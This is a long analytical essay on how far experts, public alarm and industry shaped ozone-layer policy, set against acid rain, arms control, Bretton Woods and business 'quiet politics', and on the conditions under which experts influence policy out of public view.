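West Germany received the same scientific news as the United States but did much less in response. The sociologist Reiner Grundmann (1999), in *Transnationale Umweltpolitik zum Schutz der Ozonschicht*, compared the two countries using press reports, interviews and the files of the German environment agency. West Germany's two CFC makers, Hoechst and Kali-Chemie, produced about 15% of the world's supply. In August 1976 they met interior ministry officials, who agreed with them that legislation was unnecessary. Parliament held no public hearings, and most of the public's attention to the environment went to nuclear power.

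This contrast supports the public-alarm explanation but doesn't prove it. German law required evidence of actual damage before the government could act, and the economic crisis had made ministers wary of burdening industry. West Germany also had no stratospheric research of its own in the first two years of the dispute, so Haas could equally blame a lack of domestic experts.

### The lull of the early 1980s

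Americans lost interest in the ozone layer once the spray cans had changed. Dialogue Earth's *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer* cites news story counts for 1977 to 1985 from the official United Nations history of the issue. The *New York Times* printed about 20 stories in 1982. In every other year of that period, ten leading newspapers combined printed fewer than that.

Policy was weak in these years too. In 1980 the EPA proposed extending CFC controls from spray cans to other uses, and DuPont helped found a lobbying group, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, to resist the proposal. Maxwell and Briscoe think the group was hardly necessary, since public interest had already faded. The European Community's freeze on production capacity cost its manufacturers little because they had spare capacity. The Vienna Convention of 1985 set no limits on CFCs.

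During the lull in public alarm, the experts obtained only a promise of research. They had no industry support, and they were less alarmed themselves and unsure of the danger because their own forecasts of ozone loss had fallen. The Reagan administration was also unsympathetic to new regulation. The lull therefore doesn't establish that experts need an alarmed public to obtain costly measures.

### Attention after the ozone hole

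The discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985 gave journalists a picture that people could understand. Maxwell and Briscoe argue that a "hole" attracted more attention than a declining trend ever could have. In the spring of 1986, David Doniger of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American campaign group, warned that without immediate cuts the world would face an emergency that would make the Chernobyl nuclear accident look like a rubbish fire.

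In a poll of Americans taken in December 1987 and January 1988, ozone depletion ranked 14th out of 28 environmental problems, and fewer than half of respondents expressed serious concern about it. Farm runoff and contaminated tap water worried them more. The political scientist Roger Pielke uses this poll in *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg* to argue that public opinion was not necessarily an important cause of the policy.

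The poll is useful evidence for the weak claim. It came a few months after the United States signed the Montreal Protocol and a few months before ratification. Ozone depletion ranked in the middle of a list of environmental problems, so it is unlikely to have ranked near the top of a list that included jobs, prices and war. But Dialogue Earth goes too far in concluding that governments acted without "even much awareness of the issue". Its news counts stop in 1985, just as the ozone hole became news, and it leaves out the consumers who turned against spray cans ten years earlier.

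The same article cites research by Paul Burstein on 36 policies for which opinion data existed. Congress followed public support in only half the cases, and opinion influenced Congress much more when the public opposed a policy than when the public supported one. Mild concern about ozone may therefore have mattered mostly because it meant few voters would object to controls.

In West Germany, the number of press articles about the ozone layer doubled each year from 1986 to 1988. Climate change prompted this coverage more than the ozone hole did. In January 1986 a working group of the German Physical Society warned of a climate catastrophe, and that August the news magazine *Der Spiegel* put a half-submerged Cologne Cathedral on its cover. Ozone didn't reach the front page of a German newspaper until July 1987.

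Grundmann dates West Germany's break with the British and French position to about 1986, and one of his interviewees said the government's plans were settled by about 1985. Press attention peaked in 1988, too late to have caused the change. Electoral worry is a more plausible cause, because the governing parties had taken up environmental themes as the Greens gained ground. Politicians can respond to a committed minority of voters before an issue gets much press attention.

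Britain is harder to judge because several things changed within a year, and its policy is consistent with expert influence, public alarm and industry interests. The *Guardian* reported in July 1988, a few months before Thatcher took up the issue, that shops were dropping products that contained CFCs. The Green Party won about 15% of the British vote in the European elections of June 1989. That was too late to explain Thatcher's first moves, but it may have discouraged any retreat before the London meeting a year later. Meanwhile, ICI, Britain's main CFC producer, was telling the government that an early switch to substitutes was feasible.

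### From a 20% cut to a 50% cut

In late February 1987, Winfried Lang, the Austrian diplomat who chaired the ozone negotiations, thought governments could agree to cut CFCs by no more than 10 to 20% over the next decade. That September, they agreed to a 50% cut. Public pressure in Europe is one possible reason for the larger cut.

Early in 1987, American campaigners tried to create public pressure in Britain by helping bring about television interviews, press articles and parliamentary questions. They were successful enough that in April the British government asked the State Department to restrain them. American officials also kept in close contact with the media, and Lang later wrote that the officials had tried to build public expectations that would move reluctant delegations. He left open whether this had worked or whether the Europeans had reconsidered on their own.

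The evidence favours the second answer, at least for 1987. Britain remained among the most reluctant countries despite the publicity. West Germany was already prepared to support a 50% cut in February, yet *Transnational Policy Networks and the Role of Advocacy Scientists* (Grundmann, 2002) found only two reports on ozone in the German press in the weeks before Montreal, compared with eight in the *New York Times* alone. Grundmann takes the difference as a sign that more coverage accompanied more active policy. Coverage does distinguish the United States from Europe as a whole, but it can't explain why West Germany was so much keener than Britain.

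The Würzburg meeting in April and Britain's departure from the Community's drafting committee in July fit the dates better. Grundmann adds that by March and April, industry representatives had either left the national delegations of the Community and Japan or lost control of them. Few newspaper readers would have noticed these events.

### Did consensus matter less than campaigning?

More broadly, Grundmann argues that Haas credits the wrong kind of expert influence. He thinks that rival networks of scientists, officials, companies and campaigners fought over ozone policy, and that the network favouring controls won because it gained public credibility. Its most important members were what he calls advocacy scientists, such as Rowland, Molina and later Crutzen, who combined scientific judgements with political demands. Rowland called first for a ban on CFCs in spray cans and later for a general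 ban. Grundmann says that, strictly speaking, there was no epistemic community before the joint assessments. The assessments gave controls a scientific justification, but he doubts that they were the main cause of the agreements.

His interviews provide the best support for this. In 1987, nobody could yet rule out a natural cause for the ozone hole. If supporters of a treaty had based it on the hole and the cause had turned out to be natural, the case for controls would have collapsed. The negotiators therefore officially relied on the Würzburg forecasts of gradual worldwide loss.

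Unofficially, everyone was thinking about the ozone hole. Watson showed pictures of it in Montreal, and one participant compared the delegates to a jury told to disregard evidence: "You can strike it from the record but it's in their brain." Everyone Grundmann asked, apart from those who defended the official version, said the hole had been decisive in getting the compromise.

Haas can fairly reply that Rowland, Molina and Crutzen belonged to the epistemic community, since all three appear on UCLouvain's list of the people he counted as members. His definition requires members to share a policy aim, so a scientist who calls for a ban can still be one. Farman and Watson are also on the list, and Haas had allowed for experts whose own findings shock officials into asking for help.

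The delegates' alarm is also different from public alarm. A delegate who sees a frightening chart at a conference may change his mind even if nobody at home has heard of it. Grundmann measured media attention rather than using opinion polls because he argued that political elites pay more attention to the press. His evidence is therefore much more informative about elites than about voters.

Even so, if campaigning scientists belong to the community, some of its influence came through newspapers and public hearings, and Haas can't treat publicity as a wholly separate cause. Experts helped create the public alarm: in West Germany, scientists' statements and findings prompted much of the coverage until after 1989, when politics prompted more of it.

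### The same chemistry, described in two ways

Karen Litfin, a political scientist, criticised Haas on different grounds, arguing in *Ozone Discourses* (1994) that how people framed the science mattered more than how much scientists agreed. She called the people who translated findings for officials "knowledge brokers". The findings did not determine a policy, and opponents of controls could draw on the same facts as supporters.

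In their 1986 dispute, DuPont and the EPA framed the ozone problem differently. DuPont asked how much ozone the world would lose, and concluded that current emissions posed no imminent hazard, although continued growth would. This framing led to a cap on production. EPA officials asked what would stop chlorine from building up in the atmosphere, and concluded that it would take an immediate cut of 85%.

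The build-up stops when emissions equal the amount that natural processes remove. If an 85% cut was enough to stop it, those processes were removing only about 15 tonnes for every 100 emitted. Freezing emissions at 100 tonnes a year would have let another 85 accumulate in the first year. Both sides could accept these figures and still disagree, because one cared about the forecast damage to the ozone layer and the other about the amount of chlorine.

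Litfin's argument also helps explain why American policy became much stricter in 1986, even though the experts' forecasts had become less worrying and their models could not explain the ozone hole. A new emphasis on chlorine and on acting before the damage was certain can account for the change, but better agreement about the size of the danger can't.

Haas would answer that he had already described experts as interpreting problems for officials. The chlorine argument worked because scientists agreed on the basic reactions, even though they disagreed about the forecasts. Another framing, the talk of hats and sunglasses, did not change the American position.

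His answer is convincing on the first point, but Litfin is right that agreement on causes was not enough. EPA officials did much of the framing, and they could have chosen DuPont's framing without contradicting any chemist. Researchers studying expert influence therefore have to examine who framed the problem as well as who agreed on its causes.

### Why DuPont changed sides

In the mid-1970s DuPont, which sold CFCs under the name Freon, had more than half of American CFC capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. The decline of the spray can had left American manufacturers with too many factories and caused them to lose an estimated 20% of the global market. Adjusted for inflation, CFC prices stayed flat for more than a decade.

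DuPont spent about $70 million on CFC substitutes in the second half of the 1970s, according to the political scientist Robert Falkner in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*. In 1976 the company identified HFC-134a, a chlorine-free compound that later became the leading replacement in refrigeration, and in 1980 it patented a way to make the compound. It then stopped funding the research because no customer would pay more for a substitute while CFCs were legal and the case against them was weakening.

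In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mack McFarland, reviewed the evidence again. CFC use was growing because demand from refrigeration, car air conditioning and foams had more than replaced the demand lost from spray cans. Using models like those in the international assessment, they found that continued growth would significantly reduce ozone under almost every scenario. They recommended holding production at existing levels, and senior managers agreed. In September DuPont announced that it would support international limits.

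DuPont said it had followed the science. Maxwell and Briscoe think that profit and fear of American regulation were at least as important. Steed also believed that strict domestic rules were inevitable unless the industry acted. An international treaty would bind DuPont's foreign competitors too, and might be less strict than an American law.

It could also create a better business. DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much as the two main CFCs. The change in revenue is

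new revenue ÷ old revenue = share of old volume still sold × price ratio

If substitutes replaced only 40% of the old volume of CFCs but sold for five times the price, revenue would double (0.4 × 5 = 2). Profit would depend on the cost of the new factories, which was high. Customers could afford the higher price because the chemical was a small part of the cost of a refrigerator, but they would pay it only if governments took the cheaper CFCs off the market.

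When DuPont came to support regulation in 1986, the new factors were evidence about growing emissions and a more serious threat from the EPA, and experts contributed to both. The profit motive does not explain the change. HFC-134a had been a candidate substitute for ten years, and CFCs had been a poor business for nearly as long. If the hope of selling substitutes had been enough, DuPont should have asked for regulation in 1980, when it instead organised a lobby against it.

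This supports Haas's best reply to the industry explanation, that the experts influenced DuPont too. The company had hired McFarland, an atmospheric scientist, in the early 1980s, and he could explain the scientists' reasoning to its managers. A firm without such people might have noticed the danger and the opportunity later.

DuPont changed its position a second time after the NASA-led panel reported in March 1988 on ozone losses over the Northern Hemisphere. McFarland, the panel's only industry member, and Steed recommended ending nearly all production, and within days DuPont announced a complete phase-out. A company official later testified that nobody had discussed the financial consequences that week.

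The speed of the decision fits the view that DuPont followed the science, and its earlier plans explain how it was able to. Maxwell and Briscoe argue that the company had already chosen substitutes in 1986, so the report only hastened the change. CFCs brought in only 2% of its revenue in 1987. Falkner points out that the report didn't require any particular response, and that other producers could have kept defending the Montreal limits, as most of the industries that used CFCs did. Commercial strategy explains why DuPont acted first, though the science determined the timing.

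### Companies and the London phase-out

Falkner argues that industry had the most influence after 1987, through what he calls technological power. Governments had no plans to invent substitutes themselves, so companies' investments determined which cuts seemed possible.

The companies that used CFCs mattered as much as those that made them. Electronics firms had insisted that they could not clean circuit boards without CFC-113. Some then found other cleaning methods or redesigned the process to make cleaning unnecessary, and world consumption of CFC-113 fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992. Manufacturers of refrigerators and air conditioners had the same scientific reports and the same treaty, but they had close ties with the chemical companies and waited for them to supply a substitute. Their use of ozone-depleting substances rose from about 420,000 tonnes in 1985 to more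 than 480,000 in 1990.

European spray-can makers did what American makers had done before them. Once Johnson Wax and others began to advertise "ozone friendly" products, the rest of the industry switched to hydrocarbons, which were cheaper in the long run than the chemical industry's substitutes. Consumers and companies together thus made it easier for governments to consider a full phase-out before the London meeting of 1990.

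Falkner also credits Hoechst with helping to turn the European Community from reluctance to leadership, but the order of events supports only part of this claim. Hoechst accepted an eventual phase-out in December 1988, in response to a parliamentary commission that had called for a 95% cut, and this may have encouraged ministers. It announced its ambitious target of 1995 in April 1989, too late to influence the Community's decision a month earlier on a ban by 2000. Greenpeace's best-known protest, in which activists climbed cranes at the Hoechst works in Frankfurt, took place after that announcement.

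Industry's influence is clearest in the London agreement's lack of binding limits on HCFCs. DuPont and other companies had invested in these substitutes, which do less damage than CFCs but still contain chlorine. The experts' causal belief that chlorine destroys ozone gave governments a reason to limit HCFCs too, but governments adopted only a non-binding aim of ending their use by 2040, or by 2020 if possible. They did agree to phase out methyl chloroform over the chemical industry's objections, when electronics firms were already learning to do without such solvents.

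### Which decisions needed more than experts

The three explanations overlap, so no single ranking of them fits every decision.

| Decision | Expert influence | Public alarm | Industry's change of position |
|---|---|---|---|
| US spray-can ban, 1978 | Raised the alarm | Probably necessary | CFC makers resisted; sellers of sprays helped |
| Vienna Convention, 1985 | Largely sufficient | Little sign of it | Unnecessary |
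| US negotiating position, 1986 | Best explanation of its strictness | Some help | Reduced opposition |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Necessary | Strong among delegates, unproven among voters | Probably necessary for deep cuts |
| Britain's turn, 1988–89 | Plausible | Plausible | Plausible |
| London phase-out, 1990 | Necessary | Helped in Europe | Necessary for the timetable |

Among the costly decisions, the American position of November 1986 best supports Haas. DuPont had asked only for a limit on growth, and most Americans were not seriously worried even a year later, so neither industry interests nor public alarm explains why officials went so far. The experts' belief about chlorine and the EPA's choice to make chlorine build-up the central question together explain it.

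Industry's position mattered in getting other governments to accept half of those cuts. Once the industry admitted that it could develop substitutes within about five years, opponents could no longer say that deep cuts were impossible. Litfin described a chicken-and-egg problem, in which companies needed regulation before they would produce substitutes, but in many people's minds "without the promise of substitutes there could be no regulation". DuPont made that promise in 1986. If it had kept resisting, the officials who tried to reopen the American position in the spring of 1987 would have had a powerful ally, and the experts might well have lost.

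## Which conditions let experts shape policy when the public is not paying attention?

In 1986 the political scientist William Gormley proposed that the politics of regulation depend on an issue's salience and technical complexity. He named each of the four combinations of high and low, and expected each to have its own participants, grounds for decision and ways of going wrong.

| | Low complexity | High complexity |
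|---|---|---|
| High salience | Hearing room politics | Operating room politics |
| Low salience | Street-level politics | Board room politics |

Issues that are obscure and complex, such as much of bank regulation, produce "board room politics", in which regulators and the businesses they regulate settle matters among themselves. Few outsiders could follow the argument even if they were interested. This is awkward for Haas's theory because low salience and high complexity discourage voters from taking part but do not bring in independent experts.

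Other research on salience is mixed. Cross summarises earlier studies of when experts are persuasive. According to one, they should do best on uncertain issues that are also politically salient, and according to another, in the technocratic stages of policymaking, away from broad political beliefs. To find out what experts need besides an inattentive public, researchers have to compare cases where experts succeeded with cases where they failed.

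### Missiles and money

Adler traced the 1972 treaty limiting defences against ballistic missiles to a group of American specialists. One of the main ideas behind it was that such defences would speed up the arms race. If a country has 1,000 missiles and its rival builds a defence that can stop half of them, the country needs 2,000 missiles to pose the same threat. Both sides would then have spent a great deal without becoming safer.

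The specialists supplied the theory and, according to Adler, also produced an agenda for the negotiations, helped work out bargaining positions, researched ways to verify compliance, and suggested terms for reviewing the treaty or withdrawing from it.

Some of the public was paying attention. Residents near several American cities protested against planned missile sites in the late 1960s, and in 1969 the Senate split evenly over missile defence. The case shows how experts can influence a treaty, but it doesn't clearly show whether they can do so without public concern.

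The economic settlement after the Second World War offers a better comparison, because the same two governments agreed on one subject but not another. In *A World Economy Restored*, Ikenberry (1992) describes how American and British officials began with trade. The talks deadlocked because the State Department wanted open markets, while the British cabinet wanted to protect employment and was considering keeping preferential trade within the empire.

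Treasury officials from both countries then moved the discussion to monetary arrangements, where economists influenced by John Maynard Keynes had worked out a compromise. Countries would have a relatively open system of payments, but governments would keep enough freedom to pursue full employment at home. This compromise became the basis of the agreement signed at Bretton Woods in 1944.

Haas called this a limiting case because the experts could agree only in areas removed from "the political whirl". Ikenberry himself gave a more political explanation, that the experts' ideas prevailed because they allowed leaders to build new coalitions within and between the two governments. He also described the experts as "at best, a primitive epistemic community". Policymakers such as Henry Morgenthau, the US Treasury secretary, had brought them into government, and the group formed during the negotiations.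 Its members shared a professional outlook, but not a set of scientific beliefs about cause and effect.

American power explains why the new system was open, but not why it made so much room for the welfare state, which the State Department had not sought. Ikenberry credits the experts with that part. He also says he would be proved wrong by evidence that the leaders already had well-developed plans of this kind, or would have reached roughly the same settlement without the experts.

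### Acid rain on two continents

Power stations that burn coal or oil release sulphur dioxide, which forms acid in the air that can fall in rain hundreds of miles away. Mushkat (2017) notes that by the late 1960s the damage to Swedish lakes and forests had helped show that pollution crosses borders. Much of the sulphur reaching Scandinavia came from Britain and central Europe.

European governments set up a joint programme to measure where the sulphur came from and where it fell. In 1979 they signed a general convention on air pollution. West Germany had resisted controls but changed sides in 1982, after reports that its own forests were dying. In 1985, 21 governments adopted a protocol to cut their sulphur emissions, or the amount crossing their borders, by at least 30% from 1980 levels by 1993, but Britain refused to join.

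The United States and Canada agreed in 1980 to work towards a treaty of their own, and appointed joint groups of scientists. In 1982 Canada offered to halve its sulphur emissions in the east if the United States did the same. The Reagan administration declined and said more research was needed. The two countries did not sign an agreement until 1991, a year after Congress passed controls for domestic power stations.

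Both disputes aroused public concern. Many West Germans feared for their forests, and acid rain was a prominent national grievance in Canada. These cases can help show what blocks or assists expert advice, but Europe's success is not an example of experts shaping policy without public concern.

Each of the seven conditions below is necessary only if experts never succeed without it, so one clear success without it shows that it is not necessary. A case where experts fail even though the condition is present shows only that the condition is not enough. Judgements about the conditions have to be tentative, because seven yes-or-no conditions can combine in 128 ways and scholars have studied only a handful of cases closely.

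### Officials are unsure where their interest lies

American and British officials knew what they wanted on trade, so economists had little chance of changing their minds. But Ikenberry found that many politicians and interest groups had trouble working out their own interests in monetary arrangements because these were so complex. Leaders in both countries were also unhappy with the interwar arrangements, and the war meant they had to choose new ones. Economists could therefore tell them what their interests were as well as how to pursue them.

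Uncertainty about the science can work against experts, unlike uncertainty about what is good for the country, which gives officials a reason to ask for advice. When the science is uncertain, officials who already dislike a policy have a reason to ask for another study. The Reagan administration, for example, had a clear view of what acid rain controls would cost American utilities and used doubts about the science as a reason to wait.

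Experts may have only a short time to influence policy. Anthony Zito, whose study of European acid rain policy Cross summarises, concluded that experts are more likely to have influence early on, when nobody knows the costs of change, existing policies are unclear and a crisis has created new uncertainty. The Mediterranean scientists had this advantage. Haas recalls that most national leaders were unfamiliar with environmental issues before the Stockholm conference of 1972. Governments that have since spent decades negotiating over pollution know much better what they want.

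Experts can still be useful when officials are sure of their aims. By 1990 most governments had decided to save the ozone layer, and technical panels helped them judge which chemicals they could do without. Experts therefore seem able to change a government's aims only when officials are unsure of their interests, but able to influence how it pursues those aims even when officials are sure.

### Experts agree on the cause and the remedy

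Cross argues that expert communities have more influence when they are cohesive, and she counts personal ties, frequent meetings and shared professional standards as part of cohesion, along with agreement about findings. Members with these connections can overcome an initial disagreement on substance, and officials are more likely to trust a group whose members give the same advice. She adds that if several communities offer conflicting evidence, each will find it harder to succeed.

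The acid rain talks seem to support her. Europe's measuring programme gave governments a common set of figures, but in North America the joint group studying the damage published separate American and Canadian conclusions in 1983. The Canadians wanted to limit the sulphate falling in rain to 20 kilograms per hectare a year, and the Americans would not endorse a figure.

But the North American scientists divided by nationality, which suggests that the political dispute may have split them. Cross cites Ronald Krebs, a critic of the theory, who similarly asks whether experts merely reflect their countries' cultures and strategic interests. American scientists outside the talks were less divided. In the same year, a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences found that cutting sulphur emissions over a large area should reduce acid deposition roughly in proportion. The administration still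 did not propose controls. Success can also produce cohesion, since a regime pays for the meetings where experts get to know one another.

Arms control shows how little agreement experts may need. Adler concluded that the American community was really several factions, which shared enough common ground to act together against their rivals. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) goes further, arguing that successful arms agreements have served several purposes because nobody agreed on a single one. It describes three rival explanations of war, each with its own aim for arms control:

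- If influential groups cause wars, the aim is disarmament.
- If certain weapons cause them, the aim is to make the military balance more stable.
- If particular states cause them, the aim is to gain an advantage over those states.

The creators and supporters of the 1972 treaty were able to advance all three aims because people who disagreed about the causes of war could still favour the same limit on missile defences.

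Experts need to agree on what the government should do next, but they can succeed without agreeing on all the reasons. This is a problem for Haas's definition, which requires an epistemic community to share causal beliefs. A group united only by its support for a treaty would be closer to a political coalition.

### Experts can reach the people who decide

Italy had many marine scientists, but they had less influence on their government than Algeria's scientists had on theirs. A good explanation is that Italy lacked an effective ministry. The American arms specialists, by contrast, often worked as partners with the politicians, civil servants and military officers who made policy.

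Experts outside government usually need someone inside it to pass on their advice. May, Koski and Stramp (2016), in *Issue Expertise in Policymaking*, studied the witnesses at US congressional hearings on protecting critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems. They found that the bureaucracy was an important conduit for information but not a primary source of expertise. Both the demand for expertise and its supply varied with an issue's salience.

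Haas, along with Drake and Nicolaïdis, held that experts need access to all the senior people whose consent a policy requires. Zito's research shows how difficult this is in the European Union, where experts can make their case in many places but opponents also have many chances to stop a proposal.

Experts who rely on access can lose their influence when the leaders above their contacts change course. In the 1990s, for example, a network of scientists and strategists supported three types of programme in which American and Russian scientists cooperated on arms control and on stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. According to *Hard Problems, Soft Answers*, the programmes showed promise but many eventually faltered, and researchers have often blamed high-level politics and changing national interests.

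Experts can also succeed without a channel to officials if they can alarm the public. Molina and Rowland's warning led to a ban on most CFC spray cans largely because shoppers and legislators heard about it. When the public is not paying attention, experts cannot rely on public alarm and need a direct channel to officials.

### Harm can be measured and traced across borders

Radoslav Dimitrov, a political scientist, compared two environmental problems on which governments had agreed on binding rules, ozone depletion and acid rain in Europe, with two on which they had not, deforestation and coral reef decline. He distinguished between what scientists knew about each problem's extent, its causes, and the harm it did across borders. He found that knowledge of the cross-border harm mattered most in whether governments agreed on rules.

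He reasoned that this knowledge lets a government work out what it loses through other countries' behaviour, and therefore what it would gain from a treaty. Experts knew a good deal about why people cut down forests but had much less reliable evidence that felling trees in one country harmed its neighbours, so a minister could accept everything they said and still regard the forests as a domestic matter.

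Four cases cannot rule out other explanations. Many countries with large forests earned money from timber or wanted the land for farming, and they defended their right to use their forests. They might have rejected a binding treaty even with excellent evidence of cross-border harm.

North America shows that tracing the harm is not enough. About half of the acid deposition in eastern Canada came from the United States, while much less travelled the other way. Canada had good evidence but little to bargain with. According to *Intergovernmental Institutions*, negotiations are generally easier when states both cause a problem and suffer from it than when some are upstream of others.

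An example with invented numbers shows why. An upwind country can fit filters to its power stations for 100 million. The filters would prevent 40 million of damage at home and 120 million downwind. Together the two countries would gain 60 million, but the upwind government would lose 60 million, and more precise measurements of where the sulphur lands will not change that. It might act if its neighbour paid it at least 60 million. It would also act, even without a treaty, if foresters discovered that the damage at home was really worth 150 million.

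West Germany's change of position resembled the last possibility, because its officials came to believe that sulphur was killing German forests. Later surveys suggested that the forests had been in less danger than people feared. The Mediterranean governments also negotiated partly because they thought pollution drifted across the sea, though it mostly did not. Arms control experts had no harm to measure, because they were trying to prevent a kind of war that had never happened.

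Measured cross-border harm therefore helps but is not necessary. Governments need a credible reason to think that the problem threatens their own country. This fits most of Dimitrov's argument, but it means that a persuasive forecast, or even a mistake, can give them that reason.

### Few actors must change, and substitutes are affordable

A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and DuPont's promise of substitutes made deep cuts seem possible. The missile treaty was simpler still, because only two governments had to agree to limit an expensive system that neither had fully built.

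The Mediterranean protocol of 1980 is the clearest evidence that an agreement doesn't require few actors or cheap substitutes. Governments adopted it even though it affected thousands of towns, farms and factories, and sewage plants were expensive. Many of them later failed to build the plants, however, so having few actors and cheap substitutes may be close to necessary for getting results quickly.

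Acid rain in Europe is an intermediate case. Many power stations and factories had to change, but the cost varied greatly between countries. France was already replacing coal- and oil-fired power stations with nuclear ones, so a promise to cut sulphur by 30% required little further change. A government's signature is weak evidence of expert influence when the government was going to do what it promised anyway. Researchers who measure that influence by counting signatures will tend to overestimate it wherever substitutes are already spreading for other reasons.

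### Opponents are late, weak or divided

When most people are not following an issue, the businesses that would bear the cost of a new policy may be the only outsiders who are. Experts have a great advantage if those businesses have not yet noticed the threat. For example, Mediterranean politicians committed themselves to pollution control before they knew how strongly industry would resist it. Cross reports a related finding from European politics that experts do better when competing networks are less cohesive or less certain of their aims.

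Prepared opponents helped defeat several American bills to control acid rain during the 1980s. Electricity companies in the Midwest burned high-sulphur coal, and the miners who dug it feared for their jobs. They had powerful allies in Congress, including Robert Byrd of West Virginia, who led the Senate's Democrats.

The political obstacles to acid rain controls weakened in 1989, when George Bush, who had promised action, became president and George Mitchell of Maine, a state downwind of the Midwest, replaced Byrd as the Senate Democrats' leader. Congress passed the controls the following year. The change of leaders explains the timing better than the evidence about acid rain, which had improved over the decade.

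Even so, strong opponents do not always win. The American departments that tried to weaken the country's position on CFCs in 1987 were well placed and determined, but they lost. DuPont's change of position had divided the industry, but the experts and their allies also had to win the argument. Weak opposition therefore helps experts but is not strictly necessary. Experts cannot, by advice alone, overcome an opponent who can veto the policy and does not intend to change his mind.

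### Costs are not conspicuous to voters

The wartime economic talks suggest that the visibility of costs matters as well as their size. Tariffs affect particular industries, and workers can see when cheaper imports threaten their jobs. The rules of a monetary system may affect just as many people, but few will trace a lost job or a higher price back to those rules. Similarly, people who bought refrigerators were unlikely to notice when the coolant became more expensive, because it made up so little of the price.

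Public opinion still mattered in Ikenberry's account. He argues that experience between the wars had changed mainstream views about what governments owed their citizens and created a "diffuse public 'demand'" for new arrangements. Voters could want full employment without having an opinion on exchange rates. The experts had some freedom over the method because their aim was already popular.

The costs of acid rain controls were much easier to see. Opponents in the American Midwest could point to electricity bills and closed mines, while many of the benefits would go to lakes in New England and Canada. Cross expects experts to have a harder time persuading others when a policy is expensive, but in this case where the costs fell probably mattered as much as their total.

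A policy's costs do not have to be inconspicuous if the public wants the policy. West Germany was able to impose strict limits on large power stations in 1983, despite the high cost, because many voters were worried about the forests. An alarmed public may accept a conspicuous cost that an indifferent one would resent. But costs probably do have to be inconspicuous for an issue to stay quiet, because a visible cost gives voters a reason to start paying attention and gives opponents a way to attract that attention.

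### How the cases compare

The scores below are rough because conditions often varied between countries. The two acid rain efforts are the most useful pair to compare. Both had measurements showing that sulphur crossed borders, and both involved visible costs. They differed in how far officials' view of their own interest could shift, how far the experts agreed, and how much power the opponents had. Because all three differed at once, the comparison cannot show which was decisive.

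| Condition | Mediterranean protocol, 1980 | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | European sulphur protocol, 1985 | US–Canada talks, 1980s | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officials unsure of their interest | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Necessary to change a government's aims |
| Experts agree on cause and remedy | Mostly | Mostly | Mostly | Partly | Agreement on the next step is necessary |
| Channel to those who decide | In some countries | Yes, especially in Washington | Yes | Partly | Necessary if the public is inattentive |
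| Harm measured and traced across borders | Partly | Partly, with much reliance on forecasts | Yes | Yes | Helpful; a believable threat at home can be enough |
| Few actors and affordable substitutes | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | Helpful, above all for enforcement |
| Opponents late, weak or divided | Yes, at first | Divided | Partly | No | Helpful; a determined veto is fatal |
| Costs inconspicuous to voters | Yes, at first | Yes | No | No | Probably necessary for the issue to stay quiet |
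| *Public salience* | Low after an early alarm | Moderate in the United States | High in some countries | High in Canada | |
| *Result* | Agreement, slow enforcement | Deep cuts, later a phase-out | 30% cut, without Britain | No treaty until 1991 | |

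## What can go wrong when experts make policy out of public view?

Experts can shape policy more easily when they have access to officials, the public isn't paying attention and voters don't notice the costs, but so can companies. Experts who get their way may be wrong, or may lose control of the issue when the public takes an interest. Even if they are right, the people affected by the policy may never have agreed to it.

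### Business and quiet politics

Few voters think about takeover law, but company managers have good reason to care about it. In a hostile takeover, a buyer acquires a company against its managers' wishes, and those managers can lose their jobs. Armour, Jacobs and Milhaupt (2017) note that hostile takeovers happen regularly in only a handful of countries, because they require companies whose shares are spread among many owners.

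In *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, the political scientist Pepper Culpepper compared the law and politics of corporate control in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. According to *Quiet politics* (2011), a review that quotes the book at length, he found that the rules favoured by the managers of large firms won in every country, often against substantial political opposition. The four countries ended up with quite different rules because their managers wanted different things.

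Culpepper calls policymaking on issues that get little public attention "quiet politics". Managers do well at it because they have strong lobbying organisations and legislators and reporters defer to their knowledge of how companies work. Managers also sit on the committees that write the first draft of the rules. A politician could learn the subject and challenge them, but *The Noisy Politics of Executive Pay* (Culpepper, 2012) argues that this would not be rational while neither voters nor the media care. Social Democratic parties in the Netherlands, Sweden, France and Germany readily switched their positions on corporate governance.

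Managers can win without appearing to, as they did with the Dutch Peters Committee of 1997. The committee, chaired by a former chief executive, wrote a voluntary code of good practice for companies. Its members represented pension funds, the Amsterdam stock exchange and share-issuing companies, but not trade unions. Dutch companies largely ignored its forty recommendations, so scholars of corporate finance treat it as a textbook failure of self-regulation. Culpepper points out that the managers kept their defences against hostile takeovers, which had been their highest priority.

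This is awkward for Haas's theory because officials behaved much as he would expect. They faced a technical subject and turned to people who understood it, but the rules would restrain those same people.

In *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, Culpepper (2010) sums up his main finding as "business power goes down as political salience goes up". When the energy company Enron collapsed, for example, accounting firms' conflicts of interest suddenly became a public issue, and quiet lobbying became much less effective. But business can also win when the public is paying attention. In *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, Culpepper (2021) describes a Swiss popular vote on an inheritance tax in which business associations presented the tax as a killer of small and medium-sized firms. The press took up the phrase, which helped turn voters against the proposal.

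In the ozone case, though, officials could get competent advice from people with nothing to sell, because most of those who understood the stratosphere worked for universities and public agencies. DuPont had to hire an atmospheric scientist to follow the argument. Quiet politics can also serve groups other than business, and in the same article Culpepper cites research showing that powerful Danish unions use its methods. The danger seems greatest where the regulated companies employ most of the people who understand the subject and agree on what they want.

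Culpepper's evidence is limited in a similar way to Haas's. He mainly studied a field where managers' expertise is unusually hard to match, so his cases can't show how often business wins on quiet issues in general.

### How bank regulators came to trust banks' models

Bank regulation is harder to judge because the regulators were public servants with real expertise. Their main tool was a minimum level of capital, the money that a bank's shareholders stand to lose before its depositors and other lenders lose anything.

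In the early 1980s several developing countries struggled to repay their debts, and central bankers worried about the banks that had lent to them. According to Kapstein's *Between power and purpose* (1992), the central bankers agreed that a run on one international bank could cause a global catastrophe, but they did not at first agree on a policy to prevent it. In Haas's terms, they shared a causal belief but lacked a common policy aim, and Kapstein did not claim that they were an epistemic community. He attributed the international standard they eventually adopted to the power and shared purpose of the United States and Britain.

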